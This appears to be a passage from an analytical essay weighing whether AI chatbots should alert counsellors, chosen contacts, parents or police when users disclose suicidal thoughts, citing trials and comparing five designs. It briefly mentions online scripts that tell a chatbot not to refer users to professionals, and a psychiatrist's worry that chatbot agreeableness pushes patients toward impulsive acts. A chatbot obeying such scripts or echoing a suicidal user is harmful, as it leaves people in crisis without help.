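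The formula assumes that people who stop telling the chatbot tell nobody else. If *a* is the average good they get from confiding in a person instead, the limit becomes (*eb* − *fh*) / (*s* + *eb* − *a*). If *s* is 1, the limit rises from 27% to 40% when *a* is 0.5, and to 80% when *a* is 1. If *a* is above 1.1, escalation is worthwhile even if it ends every disclosure to the chatbot.

The limit falls if the people in most danger are the ones who stop disclosing. Suppose that escalation helps only the fifth of disclosers at highest risk, and is worth 2.5 to each of them and nothing to the rest. If *s* is 1 for everyone and only high-risk people stop disclosing, the limit falls from 27% of disclosers to 11%. People who mention suicidal thoughts but hide a plan lower *e* instead of raising *d*. If that halved *e*, the limit would fall from 27% to 12%.

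### How much good does the conversation do?

There is some evidence that software can help suicidal people without a human involved. *Suicide prevention using self-guided digital interventions* (Torok, Han and colleagues, 2020) pooled 16 randomised comparisons, with 4,398 participants, of apps and websites that people worked through alone. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly more in the groups that used them, by 0.18 standard deviations, which means the typical user ended up with fewer suicidal thoughts than about 57 of every 100 people in the comparison group. Programs that dealt with suicide directly had a clearer effect than those that treated depression. But these were structured courses of psychological self-help tested before 2020, so the results may not apply to conversations with a chatbot.

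Evidence about chatbots is weaker and mixed. Freedenthal collects it in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). In one study, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. In another, about two thirds of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a chatbot said it had improved their wellbeing, and 2.9% said it had not. Neither study could include anyone who had died. Freedenthal also counts 11 suicides that press reports had linked to chatbots by December 2025, but warns that these links don't show that chatbots caused the deaths. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, thinks suicidal patients should not use chatbots, because the chatbots' tendency to agree can lead patients to act on an impulse.

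If Frances is right, *s* is negative and preventing these conversations would be a gain. That would be a reason to fix or withdraw the chatbot, whatever a company decided about alerts. Transluce's tests suggest that chatbots have probably become safer since. As the conversations improve, more is lost each time someone is deterred from disclosing, so alerts can deter fewer people before they do more harm than good. Better detection helps only a little, since removing every false alert raises the limit on deterrence from 27% to 33% when *s* is 1.

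Also, everyone who discloses gets the full value of *s*, but only those whom an escalation reaches benefit from it. If the two benefits were equal and a quarter of disclosures led to escalation, the limit would be 20% even with no false alerts.

### Trials of handing people over

Companies can test the mildest steps by randomising users, and two research teams have done so. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied Koko, an anonymous app where people posted about their troubles and other users replied. In 2017, 29,304 people posted, and software and human moderators flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the services. About four in five gave an answer other than "very likely",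 and Koko showed them a menu of common worries with a short reply to each. They most often said that they just wanted to chat (53.1%) or that they didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%).

In a follow-up about 11 hours later, 48.9% of respondents in the questioned group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of respondents in the other group. Only 41% of people answered the follow-up. If everyone who did not answer is counted as not having used a crisis service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a crisis service for every 23 whom Koko questioned. The outcome is self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

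Koko told people who feared a police visit that this happened in less than 1% of cases. That was about right for all callers to the American line, but the rate among suicidal callers is probably 3% to 5%, so the figure understated the risk to the people in crisis whom Koko was reassuring.

Dutch researchers tried something similar and found no immediate gain. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had scored high on a helpline's anonymous test for suicidal thoughts but were unlikely to contact it. The researchers asked all 1,222 why. Half then got a reply tailored to their reason, with quotations from a former caller and from counsellors, and half got general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group followed a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The tailored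 group did say they were more likely to get in touch later.

The two results may be compatible, because Koko questioned only one of its groups, while the Dutch researchers asked both groups why they were holding back. Normally fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the helpline's contact page, so the question may have raised that share in both groups. But people who volunteer for a study and finish it are more cooperative than most, which could explain the higher share just as well. If the question does help, a chatbot could ask it at almost no cost and without alerting anyone else.

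Neither team connected users to a counsellor during the conversation, so both trials tested better referral, not a warm handoff. The best evidence on what a willing person gains from human help comes from *safety planning*, in which a clinician helps the person list, in their own words, things that help in a crisis and people to contact, in the order to try them.

In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) randomised 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to. They then followed the 655 who were released, for one year. Everyone got monitoring and emergency referral. One group also wrote a safety plan with a clinician, who later made an average of just over two follow-up calls to each person. That group had 55% fewer suicide attempts (1.06 per person per year, compared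 with 2.35) and 42% fewer suicidal events overall, including preparatory acts and hospital stays.

The gain came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have made many attempts. Similar shares of the planning group (45.3%) and the other group (46.6%) had no suicidal event during the year, but 12 people in the planning group had ten or more events, compared with 27 in the other. Planning did not lead people to use more treatment, so the plan or the calls themselves seem to have helped them.

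Other studies of safety planning have had similar results. The review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that adults with a safety plan had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). It also describes a 2018 study of American veterans in which planning and follow-up calls roughly halved suicidal behaviour over six months. The review describes this study as a randomised trial, but the researchers compared hospitals that offered planning with hospitals that did not. There is less evidence for young people. In one trial that involved their families, 92% went on to follow-up care, compared with 76% after usual care.

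A broader analysis is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials of short therapies, calls and letters for adults who had attempted suicide. The odds of another attempt were 0.72 times those in the comparison groups (interval 0.54 to 0.95). After a correction for small unfavourable trials that may never have been published, the figure was 0.84, and the interval included 1, meaning no effect. So *b* is probably positive but modest for people who accept help. All participants had agreed to take part and were already known to a hospital, a jail or a clinician, so the trials did not test alerts that the person did not want.

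Safety planning might also raise *s* without escalation. In an essay reposted by the AI Incident Database, Reiley asks whether a chatbot could refuse to continue until the user had completed a safety plan. Young adults in focus groups run by Ghosh and colleagues thought plans worked best when people mostly wrote their own, which suggests people would click through a compulsory plan. Some also doubted that automated text messages could make a plan personal enough, though these groups met in late 2022 and early 2023, when few people had used a modern chatbot.

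### Five designs

| Design | Who agrees, and when | What the user should hear beforehand | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral only | The user, by making contact | Nobody else will know unless the user gets in touch | Deters almost nobody, but few people call |
| Warm handoff | The user, during the conversation | The user can say no, and what the counsellor may do | Deters few if refusing has no consequences |
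| Contact chosen in advance | The user and the contact, before any crisis | Who may hear, what would prompt a message and what it would contain | Deters mainly those who enrol |
| Automatic alert to a parent | The parent, and perhaps the teenager when the accounts are linked | Which remarks a parent may hear about | Probably deters many |
| Police only for imminent danger | Nobody | What counts as imminent, and how often it happens | Affects few directly, but may frighten many |

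No one has measured how much any of these designs deters chatbot users, so the last column is a judgement based on evidence about disclosure to people.

A *referral* loses few disclosures, but it can lower *s* if it replaces the conversation. A reader of Freedenthal's December post, whose family had called the police, turned to Google's Gemini and said it offered only a hotline. Whiteside says in Psychiatric Times (2025) that suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot not to refer them to professionals, as Sophie Rottenberg's prompt did.

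For a *warm handoff*, *e* is the share of people who accept. If a third accepted, and the counsellor did as much good as the chatbot, the handoff could lose a quarter of disclosures and still break even, and it would probably lose far fewer. False alerts would do little harm, because people the software had misjudged could decline. Staffing is the main obstacle. In late 2025, Speaking of Suicide estimated that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT. If a third of them accepted, and each conversation took half an hour, OpenAI would need 5,000 counsellors working 40 hours a week with no gaps between conversations. They would have to cover many languages, and OpenAI would need more of them as ChatGPT gained users.

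Freedenthal has proposed something close to this, in which AI companies employ professionals to take over conversations with people who intend to act soon. It matters whether the user can refuse the transfer and who receives it. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) combines active engagement, which means working with the caller, with active rescue, which may mean sending emergency responders without the caller's consent. Users should know this before they agree to be transferred to 988.

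Letting people choose a *contact in advance* limits most of the deterrence to those who choose one. Everyone else can go on talking as before, as long as they understand that the alerts do not apply to them. People also make this choice while calm, which answers the argument that a refusal during a crisis is a poor guide to what someone wants. One participant in Ghosh and colleagues' study would have found it easier to reach out if the people in their safety plan already knew what a message meant, since explaining was an added stress. Enrolling a friend might therefore help even if no alert is ever sent. But other participants feared that anyone they told would start watching them for warning signs.

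*Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes a study of young LGBTQ people in which anyone who rated their current urge to kill themselves at 9 or 10 out of 10 was told that staff would phone. Staff notified the emergency contact only if they could not reach the person within two hours. A call lets the person explain a mistake before a friend is alerted, and OpenAI describes no such call in Trusted Contact. But asking people whether the software is wrong is not a reliable check. Of the Koko users who said they were not in crisis and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% reported having used a crisis service. People who learned the cutoff could also avoid the call by answering 8.

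The evidence of deterrence is worst for alerts to parents, since the 88% loss came from a warning that parents might hear. But parents can also help a great deal, as the family trial suggests. Letting teenagers choose which adult hears, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and helping them tell that person first might deter fewer of them. It would also protect some of those who are in danger at home.

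*Police only for imminent danger* makes *e* very small, so each visit has to do a lot of good. Suppose the police visit one in 25 people who disclose and *s* is 1. If a visit does five times as much good as a conversation, the rule does no net harm as long as it loses at most 17% of disclosures. If a visit does 25 times as much good, that limit rises to half. A narrow rule, such as acting only when the user says an attempt has begun, would be easier to explain and produce fewer false alerts.

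A company can combine these designs, but the harshest step affects how users see the milder ones. If declining a counsellor makes a police visit more likely, accepting one is no longer a free choice, and people who understand that may stop talking before the company offers a counsellor. A handoff stays voluntary only if the company doesn't count a refusal as evidence of danger.

### Protecting life, respecting choice and telling the truth

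Freedenthal predicts that alerts would silence people, and also objects to them on moral grounds. When a reader of Speaking of Suicide pointed out that chatbots had given harmful advice, Freedenthal agreed that chatbots must meet minimum conditions of safety, but argued that once they do, adults should be able to disclose suicidal thoughts without fear of losing their autonomy.

Reiley puts protecting life first. She told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that a therapist is under some obligation to escalate and ChatGPT is not. A confidant who never acts may let someone die whom a phone call would have saved, but people in danger may not confide in someone who has to act. Rottenberg confided in the chatbot and not in her therapist. One case cannot show how often either happens, and even people who care only about saving lives have to count those who would have talked but did not.

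There is a good reason not to treat the two losses as equal, however. A reviewer who reads that someone has begun an attempt knows of a particular person who may die within the hour. The people whom a rescue might later deter from disclosing are unknown, and some of them would be fine. If the person died, it would be hard to tell their parents that the company did nothing so that strangers would feel free to talk. This reasoning supports acting when an attempt is under way much more than acting on a prediction that someone will make one.

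Mishara and Weisstub (2024), in *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies*, use the difference between Samaritans and the American crisis lines to contrast three ethical premises. A moralist holds that there is a duty to prevent suicide, a libertarian that the choice belongs to the individual, and a relativist that the answer depends on the circumstances. They also question whether suicide can be rational. If it never is, a refusal of help deserves less weight. The break-even model cannot settle the disagreement between these premises, because it counts an unwanted visit as one more harm, while a libertarian thinks the visit is wrong even when its benefits outweigh its harms.

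The model also does not rule out deceit. If a company kept its alerts secret, *d* would be close to zero and almost any useful alert would pass the test. Ghosh and colleagues argue instead that systems should explain clearly when they break confidentiality, several times before and during use. Such explanations may deter some disclosures. But the policy would stay secret only until the first person came home from hospital and described what had happened, and users might then imagine something worse than the truth. Until then, people would be confiding on terms they had not accepted, including the many whom no alert would ever help.
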